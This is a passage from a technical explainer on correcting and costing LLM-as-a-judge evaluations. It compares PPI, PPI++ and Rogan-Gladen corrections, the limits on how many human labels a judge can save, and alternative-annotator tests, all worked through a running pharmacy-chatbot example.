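Chen and colleagues favour PPI++ because it is more precise, while Lee and colleagues chose Rogan-Gladen, acknowledging that it can have a higher variance. The two papers are mathematically compatible. Chen and colleagues assume that the reference set is a random draw from the same source as the test set, and leave other cases to future work. Lee and colleagues address reference sets that a team collected earlier or built to study the judge's errors, where the share of violations may be quite different from that in the test set.

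Suppose the pharmacy keeps using its 400 labels, with their base rate of 10%, to correct the judge's score on new batches of answers. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the true violation rate changes:

| True rate in the new batch | Share the judge flags | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.25% | 5% | 5.75% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
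| 20% | 22% | 20% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Rogan-Gladen is right in every row because it uses only the judge's error rates. PPI subtracts 3.5 points each time, although the bias changes with the base rate. PPI++ does worst because it relies most on the old human labels, which pull every estimate towards 10%. With a margin of about 2 points, its interval would usually miss the true rate in both changed batches.

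Lee and colleagues show the problem in a simulation where half the test outputs are correct, while the share of correct outputs in the reference set varies from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased across that range. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, as in their other simulations, and 25% of the reference outputs were correct, plain PPI would estimate that 40% of the test outputs are correct instead of 50%.

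Rogan-Gladen has its own weakness, because it assumes the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. If the pharmacy's violation rate stayed at 10% but the judge's specificity fell from 95% to 93%, estimates using the old labels would be 12.1% with Rogan-Gladen, 11.8% with PPI and 11.1% with PPI++. Such a drop is plausible because an answer's length or style can affect how often the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and combining the results.

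The pharmacy drew its 400 answers at random from the same source as the 10,000, so it can use PPI++ without assuming anything about the judge. It can also check the sampling without labeling more answers, by comparing the share the judge flagged in each set. With these sample sizes, chance alone would rarely make the two shares differ by more than 3.4 points. A larger gap would suggest that the sets come from different populations. The pharmacy should then either use Rogan-Gladen, if it has reason to believe the judge's error rates still hold, or label new answers.

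### Scores on a scale

PPI works unchanged on a 1-to-10 scale, since the bias is still the judge's average minus the human average. Rogan-Gladen becomes more complicated because a judge can confuse any score with any other. The correction has to invert a table showing how often outputs of each true score receive each judge score.

Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 items on a six-step scale like the one used for conference papers, and with a judge that favoured the middle. There were 250 true "Weak Accepts". The judge counted 312 on average, and the correction reduced this to about 265. There were 50 true "Strong Rejects", a rarer category, and the judge counted 40, which the correction raised to 54. The researchers estimated the table's 36 entries from only 200 labelled items, about ten of which would be "Strong Rejects". They suggest merging rare categories when labels are scarce.

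When the judge scores on a scale, PPI++ is also no longer always the most precise method. It applies the same weight to every step, but the step from 2 to 3 may mean much more to people than the step from 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that used three scores and varied the average human rating for its top score from 3 to 9. All the corrected intervals generally remained valid. As the steps became more uneven, the narrowest intervals came from estimating the average human rating for each judge score separately or from fitting a flexible curve.

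### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

Sometimes the question is only whether the violation rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the share of answers the judge would flag. Suppose the pharmacy has to show that fewer than 15% of its answers break the rule. At a true rate of exactly 15%, the judge would flag 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 17.75% of the answers. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the test set and in both error rates. If the pharmacy accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a chatbot that is at the limit, the threshold drops by 2.1 points to 15.7%. The judge flagged 13.5%, so the chatbot passes.

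With a limit of 12%, the threshold would be 13.2% and the chatbot would fail the test, although its true rate is 10%. It would pass with PPI++, because the corresponding one-sided upper bound is 11.7%. Similarly, in the paper's experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, tests based on PPI usually detected more of the models that were truly below the limit. Feng and colleagues accept that their test detects fewer of these models because it shows how the result depends on the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which helps a team choose a judge.

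According to the paper's abstract, the risk of wrongly passing a model stays below the chosen level even in finite samples. The theorem is weaker, because its bound includes error terms that disappear only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare or the reference set is very small, and they suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases. This limitation matters for safety tests, which often have few known failures.

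### Restricting the judge's error rates

With few labels, the measured sensitivity and specificity can be far from their true values, which can make any correction that uses them inaccurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes constrained maximum likelihood to reduce this problem. The method finds the violation rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make the counts in both sets most probable, considering only error rates within certain limits. Without the limits, it would be about as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

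The paper estimates the limits from the labelled data, though they could also come from outside knowledge of the judge. It uses 75% credible intervals, each of which has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. For the pharmacy's judge, the intervals would be about 82% to 94% for sensitivity and about 4% to 7% for the false-alarm rate. More labels would narrow both intervals.

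In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the gain from 10% more labels. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

In return, the estimate is somewhat biased. If the limits exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate stays wrong however much data the team collects. The false-alarm limits matter most when violations are rare. At a base rate of 10%, an error of 1 percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the result nine times as much as the same error in the assumed sensitivity. The method also uses the same labels to set the limits and to fit the rates, which the paper's theory doesn't cover. The pharmacy has 400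 labels and wants a valid interval, so PPI++ is the safer choice.

### Scoring a new model with labels from older ones

A team may have human labels for several older models but none for the one it wants to score. Jain and colleagues addressed this case with their data on feedback for student programs, where 14 models judged feedback from all 14. They assumed that each judge approves a fixed share of valid feedback and a fixed share of invalid feedback, whichever model wrote it. Each approval rate then follows from three numbers:

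share approved = share valid × approval rate for valid feedback + share invalid × approval rate for invalid feedback

The 14 judges and 14 models give 196 approval rates. The 42 unknowns are each model's share of valid feedback and two approval rates for each judge. A regression finds the unknown values that best fit the 196 rates and the available human labels.

Using many judges helps because each one provides little information. A judge that approves 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback has a J of 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. If one model's feedback is valid 93% of the time and another's 86.5%, the judge's approval rates for them differ by only 1.4 points.

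The regression, calibrated on five labelled datasets, was off by at most 1.2 percentage points. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 points, and a majority vote was off by up to 14.8, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. The best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges objected, was off by up to 2.8 points, but the researchers also needed human labels to choose that threshold. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the team's centre at the National University of Singapore, the regression beat every voting rule even when calibrated on only one labelled dataset.

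The result comes from one task and only six labelled models, five of which had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Jain and colleagues call fixed approval rates a strong assumption, and it may fail elsewhere, as it did for the biology answers in Fiedler's study. A team that relies on the regression for a new model should label at least a small random sample of that model's outputs. This would reveal a large error, but not an error of a point or two.

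## What the judge saves compared with human labelling

The usual argument for a judge, that a verdict costs far less than a human label, leaves out the human labels that a corrected estimate also needs. A team that has those labels could report their average without using the judge. The pharmacy should therefore compare the cost of using the judge with the cost of labelling all 10,000 answers, and with the cost of labelling a random sample just large enough for the precision it wants.

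### What a label and a verdict cost

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared six Rwandan clinicians with five LLM judges and recorded the cost of both. Community health workers in Rwanda had written questions of the kind they might ask a clinician, and five language models and local clinicians had answered them. The study used about 3,000 answers to 524 of these questions. Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. They discussed any scores more than one point apart, with a third clinician supervising. The LLM judges used the same criteria and four scored examples.

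The clinicians' fee was about $9.17 per answer. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.1, cost 11.8 cents per answer in English and 12.2 cents in Kinyarwanda, so a clinician's evaluation cost about 75 times as much as the judge's.

The verdicts were also worse. Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on 4 of the 11 criteria, and a weighted panel of judges was equivalent on 5. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although the clinicians found bias in some. The prompt was simple and newer models may do better, but these judges could not have replaced the clinicians without a correction.

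### The example at those prices

Suppose the pharmacy pays $9.17 per label and 12.2 cents per verdict. Its judge has to grade the 400 labelled answers as well as the 10,000 others:

| | Human labels | Verdicts | Cost | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 10,000 | 0 | $91,700 | 0.6 points |
| Judge, corrected with PPI++ | 400 | 10,400 | $4,900 | 2.0 points |
| Label a random sample | about 860 | 0 | $7,900 | 2.0 points |

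Using the judge saves 95% compared with labelling every answer, but only 37% compared with labelling a random sample. A random sample without a judge already saves 91%, so most of the 95% comes from accepting a wider margin of error. To match the 0.6-point margin, the pharmacy would still need more than 4,400 human labels, however many answers the judge graded.

The 37% saving depends on the prices of labels and verdicts. It is unclear whether the $9.17 went to each of the three clinicians or covered all of them. If each received it, a label would cost $27.51 and the saving would be 48%. When labels are cheap, the judge can cost more than it saves. At 50 cents per label, 860 labels would cost $430, while 400 labels and 10,400 judge verdicts would cost about $1,470.

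Verdicts make up a quarter of the judge's $4,900, and the pharmacy doesn't need all of them. For the same 2.0-point margin, the cheapest plan is to have the judge grade about 4,200 answers and people label 431 of those. This costs about $4,500, a saving of 43%. The best number of judged answers per labelled answer is:

√[r² / (1 − r²) × price of a label / price of a verdict]

Here r² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the pharmacy it is 0.557, so the ratio is 9.7. Even with this plan, the pharmacy's judge saves money only if a label costs at least five times as much as a verdict. For a judge with an r² of 0.2, a label would have to cost about 18 times as much as a verdict.

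Running the judge three times on all 10,400 answers would also raise the pharmacy's total to about $7,500 and eliminate nearly all of the saving. Testing repeatability on only the 400 labelled answers would cost less.

None of these figures includes the cost of setting up the judge. The pharmacy needs a written criterion and a pilot batch either way, but using the judge also requires someone to write and tune the prompt, run the judge, and handle failed or badly formatted verdicts. The original plan saves about $3,000 compared with a random sample, which would cover 40 hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour. If the pharmacy only needs to estimate one violation rate once, it might reasonably label 860 answers and skip the judge.

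### How far a judge can stretch the labels

The efficiency factor is the number of human labels a team would need without the judge, divided by the number it needs with the judge to reach the same precision. For the pharmacy it is 861/400, or 2.15.

This factor is limited because the judge's verdict predicts only part of the variance in the human labels. That part is r², or 55.7%, and it comes from flagged answers being far more likely to be violations than cleared ones. The other 44.3% comes from differences between answers with the same verdict, such as those between real violations and false alarms among the flagged answers.

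More verdicts reduce the uncertainty in the part that the judge can predict. Only human labels reduce the uncertainty in the rest. If the judge grades T answers in all, people label m of them and b is the base rate, the variance of the PPI++ estimate can be rewritten as:

b(1 − b) × [r²/T + (1 − r²)/m]

As T grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves b(1 − b) × (1 − r²)/m. The human labels alone have a variance of b(1 − b)/m. Dividing the second by the first gives the largest possible efficiency factor:

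maximum efficiency factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

The pharmacy's maximum is 1/0.443 = 2.26, so its 400 labels can be equivalent to at most about 900, even if the judge grades a million answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit when the verdicts are yes or no and the labelled answers are drawn at random. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) applies the same idea to automatic metrics in general, rating them by how many human labels they save.

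A judge's sensitivity and specificity do not fix its r², because r² also depends on the base rate:

r² = J² × b(1 − b) / [p(1 − p)]

J is Youden's J, which is 0.85 for the pharmacy's judge, and p is the share of answers that the judge flags. This gives:

| Base rate of violations | Agreement rate | r² | Maximum efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.41 | 1.69 |
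| 10% | 94.5% | 0.56 | 2.26 |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.72 | 3.63 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.43 | 1.76 |

Each value in the r² column is also the largest share of human labels that the judge can save. At a base rate of 50%, it can save up to 72% of them. At 1%, it can save only 13%, even though its agreement rate is higher, because most of its flags are then false alarms. If a developer improves a chatbot until violations are rare, the same judge will therefore save fewer labels than before.

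### A judge no better than the model it grades

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score, r² is at most one half. The efficiency factor then can't exceed 2, so a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes when grading them. In the most favourable case, the judge flags all 10 bad answers and its mistakes are all false alarms. Half of its flags are then wrong, and the maximum efficiency factor is 1.8. If the judge instead raises five false alarms and misses five bad answers, the maximum falls to 1.25. If it passes every answer, it still makes 10 mistakes, but its verdicts are useless and the factor is 1.

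The pharmacy's judge can achieve a factor of 2.26, slightly above the limit of 2, because it is more accurate than the theorem assumes. The chatbot breaks the rule in 10% of its answers, while the judge is wrong about only 5.5%. For a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the paper gives a limit of 2/ε. The pharmacy's ε is 0.55, so its limit is 3.6, well above 2.26.

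Dorner and colleagues then measured correlations on real benchmarks. On MMLU, they again used the answers of leading 2024 models in place of the answer key. The maximum efficiency factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' preferences as the truth, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

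A judge can provide more information by giving a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 405B, using the probability it assigned to each evaluated model's answer. The factor rose for every model. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. All these factors assume an unlimited supply of verdicts, so a real project would save less. In the earlier work the paper reviews, PPI rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, and never doubled it.

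The judges in these experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any judge, including a poorly instructed crowdworker. Its main assumption is that grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. The researchers expect larger savings where grading is much easier, or where a team has plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Grading is probably much easier than answering when the judge only checks whether an answer names a dose, but not when it has to check whether the dose is right for a particular patient.

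### When Rogan-Gladen needs more labels, not fewer

The correction method also affects the saving. The pharmacy could spend the same $4,900 on 400 labels and 10,400 verdicts with any of the three corrections:

| Correction | Margin of error | Human labels alone for the same margin | Cost of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.7 points | 461 | $4,200 |
| PPI | 2.4 points | 616 | $5,600 |
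| PPI++ | 2.0 points | 861 | $7,900 |

With the Rogan-Gladen estimate, running the judge costs more than the human labels it saves. If the judge is worse, the estimate can be less precise than the average of the 400 human labels alone.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares two ways to use the same human labels. One is to average them directly. The other is to measure the judge's error rates with them, then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to an unlimited number of the judge's verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan-Gladen is more precise only when both are above 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 85.4%.

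Just above that threshold, Rogan-Gladen is better only when about half the outputs are positive. At 90%, it is better for base rates between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, for base rates between 6% and 94%. For the pharmacy's judge, which has unequal error rates, it is better between about 8% and 87%. The true violation rate of 10% is just inside that range.

These thresholds are related to the limit of 2 on the efficiency factor. With unlimited verdicts, the efficiency factor of Rogan-Gladen is r²/(1 − r²), which is above 1 only if r² is above one half. Under the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, r² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. For such a judge, Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than a random sample of human labels alone. PPI++ can still gain something, because it gives a poor judge less weight.

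Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge compared answers from Alpaca-13B, an early open model, with answers from other models. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat using the human votes alone, although the stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. Noisy votes probably account for part of the shortfall, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

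The researchers used four judges to estimate GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another set of paired answers. GPT-4.1-mini qualified on this set, though it had failed on Chatbot Arena. Whether the labels are better used to check a judge therefore depends on the task as well as the judge model.

Correcting a good judge with a small reference set can also make its ranking worse. When the researchers corrected GPT-4.1's verdicts on Chatbot Arena using 10% of the comparisons as the reference set, the number of fully correct rankings in 100 random splits fell from 86 to 46. With 40% of the comparisons, the correction raised the number from 61 to 75. The correction removed bias in both cases, but with few labels the noise it added outweighed the benefit of removing the bias.

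### Weak and uneven judges

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured how little a weak judge can contribute. They studied systems that search for documents and then write an answer from them, and estimated two rates for a system based on the open model Apertus 8B. One was task success, the share of questions it answered correctly. The other was policy adherence, which also requires the system to decline when the search has failed to find the necessary documents. They started with 200 fully labelled outputs and added up to 5,000 that only GPT-4o mini had judged:

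| Outputs with only a verdict | Width of 95% interval, policy adherence | Width of 95% interval, task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 8.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 5,000 | 8.0 points | 11.5 points |

Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the 5,000 verdicts narrowed the interval about as much as 75 extra labels would have for policy adherence and 35 for task success. The average error of the estimates barely changed. Von Däniken and colleagues attribute the small gain to false positives. The judge recognised 88% of the system's correct answers but also accepted 43% of its wrong ones. The true false positive rate may be lower, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the benchmark's reference answer exactly, so some of the apparent false positives could be correct answers in different words.

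A judge may also be good on some outputs and poor on others. PPI++ gives all the judge's verdicts the same weight, so the poor ones dilute the good ones. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (Xu and Sun, 2026), this often makes the gains from PPI++ small or negligible in practice. The paper's method, filtered PPI, uses the labelled data to find the kinds of output on which the verdicts are informative. It leaves the other verdicts out of the correction in both the labelled and the unlabelled data, so the estimate stays unbiased.

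In one example, a prediction rises with the true value over half its range and falls over the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gives the prediction no weight. Using the prediction on only one half of the range lowers the variance by up to 16% compared with using labels alone.

The same thing could happen if the pharmacy's chatbot answered half its users in English and half in Spanish. Suppose 10% of the answers in each language are violations. The judge is as good as before in English, but it flags 10% of the Spanish answers at random. r² across both languages is then 0.16, so the judge can save at most 16% of the human labels. If the pharmacy uses only the English verdicts in the correction, it can save up to 26%. It still needs human labels in both languages, because the Spanish violations count towards the total. Real judges can differ between languages too. In the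 Rwandan study, four of the five judges were further from the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English, although the difference was uncertain for one of them.

Xu and Sun also applied their method to 39,716 comparisons of chatbot answers, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The judge agreed with people's preferences 68% of the time. If such a judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, its r² is about 0.13, so without filtering it could save at most about 13% of the labels. Filtering can raise that figure only if the judge is noticeably better on some outputs than on others, and a team needs enough labels to identify those outputs.

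### Where a judge saves more

All these limits apply to estimating a single rate, but not to cases where every output needs a verdict, which a random sample can't provide. A clinic that wants to stop dangerous advice before it reaches a patient has to check each answer. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the earlier study that collected the Rwandan clinicians' ratings, estimates that if each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, human checks would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 fee. At 12.2 cents per verdict and 250 working days, a judge would cost about $1.8 million. It would save that money only if its individual verdicts were good enough to act on, perhaps with a person checking the doubtful ones.

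A judge also saves labelling in a search for rare failures. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's 10,000 answers are violations and the pharmacy wants examples to show its developers. The judge flags 585 answers, and 90 of them are real violations. Having the judge grade all 10,000 costs $1,220, and having people check the flagged ones costs about $5,400, for a total of about $6,600. People labelling answers at random would have to read about 9,000 to find 90 violations, at a cost of about $82,500.

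The judge therefore saves 92% of the labels in this search, although at the same base rate it could save only 13% of the labels needed to estimate the violation rate. Many false alarms are acceptable here because a person can dismiss each one. But the search finds only the violations the judge can recognise. It misses the other 10, which may be of a kind the developers most need to see.

A team can also reuse the same labels when it tests many versions of a model. Suppose the pharmacy tests 20 versions of its chatbot, with 10,000 answers from each. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every version, 400 labels are enough to correct all 20 scores with Rogan-Gladen, which allows the violation rate to vary. The labels and verdicts together cost about $28,000. Reaching the same 2.7-point margin with human labels alone would take 461 labels per version, or about $84,500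 for all 20. The judge therefore cuts the cost by two thirds, whereas it saves nothing for a single version. An error in the measured sensitivity or specificity affects all 20 scores in the same direction, so it distorts comparisons between versions less than it distorts the individual scores.

If the pharmacy can't assume equal error rates and collects 400 new labels for every version, it gets only the smaller savings of a single estimate.

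Speed may matter more than money during development. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a study of summaries of patient records, the best-performing judge, o3-mini, took 22 seconds per evaluation. At that pace, 10,000 verdicts would take about 61 hours in sequence, or under 40 minutes with 100 running at once. A developer could change the chatbot and see the judge's verdicts the same morning, while clinicians would need days to label a few hundred answers. The developer still has to wait for the human labels to get the first corrected score, so most of the time is saved on later versions.

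## Deciding whether the judge is good enough

The pharmacy's judge is wrong about 5.5% of answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision the pharmacy is making, so it should set a limit before it measures the error. The limit depends on whether the pharmacy will use scores, rankings or single verdicts, on the smallest difference that would change its plans, and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

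### Tracking a trend between versions

Suppose the pharmacy has the judge grade 10,000 answers from each new version of its chatbot to see whether violations are falling. A large bias does little harm here if it is nearly the same for every version. The danger is a change in the judge's error rates, and how much change the pharmacy can tolerate depends on the drop it needs to detect:

| | Drop from 10% to 5% | Drop from 10% to 8% |
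|---|---|---|
| Drop in the share flagged | 4.25 ± 0.9 points | 1.7 ± 0.9 points |
| Rise in the false-alarm rate that would hide the drop | 3.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Drop after correcting each version with 400 labels of its own | 5 ± 2.6 points | 2 ± 2.8 points |

The second row shows how far the false-alarm rate could rise on the new version before the measured drop fell within its margin of error. The judge is good enough if the pharmacy would change its plans only if violations halved. The pharmacy can label 400 answers from each version, correct both scores with PPI++ and still see the drop clearly.

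If a 2-point drop matters, the pharmacy has to rely on the uncorrected shares and assume that the false-alarm rate rises by less than 0.8 points. Checking that assumption would take several thousand labels per version. Even with 800 labels per version, the corrected drop would have a margin of 2 points, so the pharmacy would detect a true 2-point drop only about half the time. The same calculation applies to ranking two unrelated chatbots, but the judge is less likely to have equal error rates on them.

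### Certifying that violations stay below 12%

All of the judge's bias matters for a certificate, so the pharmacy needs the corrected score. The PPI++ interval runs from 8% to 12%, and its upper end is exactly at the limit.

Whether the chatbot passes depends on how much risk the pharmacy accepts of certifying a chatbot whose true rate is 12%. If it accepts a 5% risk, the one-sided upper bound is 11.7% and the chatbot passes. If it accepts only 2.5%, the bound is 12.0% and the result is a tie. Either risk is defensible, but the pharmacy has to choose one before it sees the estimate, or it will be tempted to pick whichever gives the answer it wants.

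Passing also depends heavily on luck. At the 5% risk, the estimate must be below about 10.3%, and a chatbot with a true rate of 10% would pass only about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 950 labels instead of 400. At $9.17 each, the clinicians' fee in the Rwandan study, the extra 550 would cost about $5,000. Without the judge, the pharmacy would need about 1,900 labels. So the judge is accurate enough to be useful for this certificate, but 400 labels are too few.

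### Acting on single verdicts

Suppose the pharmacy blocks every answer the judge flags. Out of 10,000 answers, it stops 900 violations and 450 clean answers, and lets 100 violations through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a blocked clean answer.

Blocking the flagged answers is better than blocking nothing if 900 violations do more harm than 450 wrongly blocked answers, so a violation must be more than half as harmful as a false alarm. The pharmacy could also block everything. Compared with that, using the judge lets through 8,550 clean answers and 100 violations, which is better as long as a violation is less than about 85 times as harmful as a false alarm.

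A user taking a dangerous dose could easily be worse than 85 unanswered questions. In that case the flags are still useful, but the pharmacy can't rely on the judge's clearances alone. The range also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of answers were violations, acting on the judge's verdicts would make sense when letting a violation through is between 5.5 and 940 times as bad as a false alarm.

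### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often have no such costs to work with. They want to know whether a judge can do the work of a human labeller. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test, the alt-test, which needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 outputs:

1. The people and the judge label the same randomly chosen outputs.
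2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each output, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. The judge's advantage probability is the share of outputs on which it matches the others at least as well as that person does. The person's advantage probability is the reverse. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's probability is higher than the person's minus a tolerance, ε (epsilon), which credits the judge for being cheaper.
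5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

A judge passes only if there is enough evidence that it is at most ε worse, so it may fail just because there were too few labels.

In the pharmacy's case, suppose three labellers grade the same 100 answers and each errs independently on 5% of them. The judge does at least as well as a given labeller on about 95.3% of answers, and the labeller does at least as well as the judge on about 95.7%. Both figures are high because the two tie on nearly all the answers. The figures differ by less than half a percentage point, so the judge would normally pass with an ε of 0.1.

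But some very poor judges would pass too. With an ε of 0.1 and enough answers, a judge can be wrong on up to 16% of them and still pass when the labellers are wrong on 5%. A judge that never flags anything is wrong on only 10%, so it would usually pass on the pharmacy's 400 answers if three people had labelled each one.

The paper's own data include a similar case. On one aspect of a set of summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Only Mistral 7B passed on this aspect, because no other model gave the top score about as often. But its scores across the whole set had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues treat the match in overall scores partly as a real form of alignment that correlation misses. For unbalanced labels, they propose a version of the test that gives more weight to answers with the rarer label. The pharmacy should use that version, because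 the judge that never flags anything would clearly fail it.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. They set ε at 0.2 where the labellers were experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a plain prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. All six models passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the summaries or on MT-Bench. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on the summaries, so at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

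MT-Bench was the exception, although Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people there more often than people agreed with each other. The newer GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons, including ties, but did not win against any of the three experts, even with the most generous ε. The test had little data. Each expert had labelled about 82 comparisons, and most comparisons had only two labels, so excluding one expert usually left only one other person's label for judging both GPT-4o and the excluded expert. The result doesn't justify replacing an expert with GPT-4o, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse.

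Results also varied within a dataset, so a single pass for the whole set can hide failures. On chatbot answers to queer teenagers, every model passed for sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine aspects.

### Whether the tolerance is a price or an allowance

The choice of ε often decides the result. Calderon and colleagues varied it and found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value researchers can justify, for example by the cost of labelling or the consequences of mistakes. But they give no formula for turning these into a value, and their rule of thumb depends only on who the labellers are.

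At $9.17 for a label and 12.2 cents for a verdict, replacing one labeller with the judge saves about $905 per 100 answers. An ε of 0.1 allows the judge roughly 10 more mistakes than a person in those 100 answers, so using the judge makes sense only if each extra mistake costs less than about $90. The ε of 0.2 recommended for experts lowers that limit to about $45. With crowdworkers at 50 cents a label, an ε of 0.1 gives a limit of less than $4.

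The rule of thumb therefore allows the most error where labels are expensive, even though mistakes on those tasks are often expensive too. If a wrong label cost the pharmacy $1,000, ε should be about 0.009. For a 50% chance of proving that its judge met this standard, the pharmacy would need three labels on each of about 12,000 answers, which is more than the whole test set. It would do better to have people label the answers that matter. The standard values of 0.1 to 0.2 are conventions, and a principled choice of ε requires an estimate of what a mistake costs.

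*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the alt-test by a team that includes all three of its creators, replaces ε with a margin that depends on how much people disagree. The test draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's verdict, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement in the all-human and mixed panels. Disagreement (1 − alpha) may be at most 10% higher in the mixed panel. For example, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56 if the human panel's is 0.60, but only to 0.89 if the human panel's is 0.90.

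Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that never flags anything fails this test. If each labeller errs on 5% of answers, the pharmacy's all-human panel has an alpha of about 0.60. Swapping in the pharmacy's judge lowers alpha to 0.59, which is within the margin, but swapping in the one that never flags anything lowers it to 0.26.

The 10% comes from simulations with known correct labels, not from costs. With 200 items, simulated judges that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. The simulations varied accuracy in fairly large steps, so a judge only slightly worse than people could pass more than 5% of the time. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

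The two tests adjust the margin in opposite directions when people disagree a lot. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller ε, because weak labellers are easy to beat. *AltRA-Test* uses a larger margin, on the grounds that a subjective task naturally produces more variation. That margin can become too large. A judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

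Newer models still need to be tested this way. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of 201 model-dataset combinations, 71 passed with a standard step-by-step prompt, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement between people was 0.90, and swapping in even the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

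Neither test measures the bias of an average score. The pharmacy's judge would probably pass both and still overstate the violation rate by 3.5 points, so a pass would not help with the certificate.

### Escalation with a guarantee

A judge that isn't good enough overall may still be good enough on the answers where its confidence is high. The pharmacy could act on those verdicts and send the rest to a person, which is known as escalation. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the confidence cut-off so that the verdicts a team keeps agree with people at a guaranteed rate.

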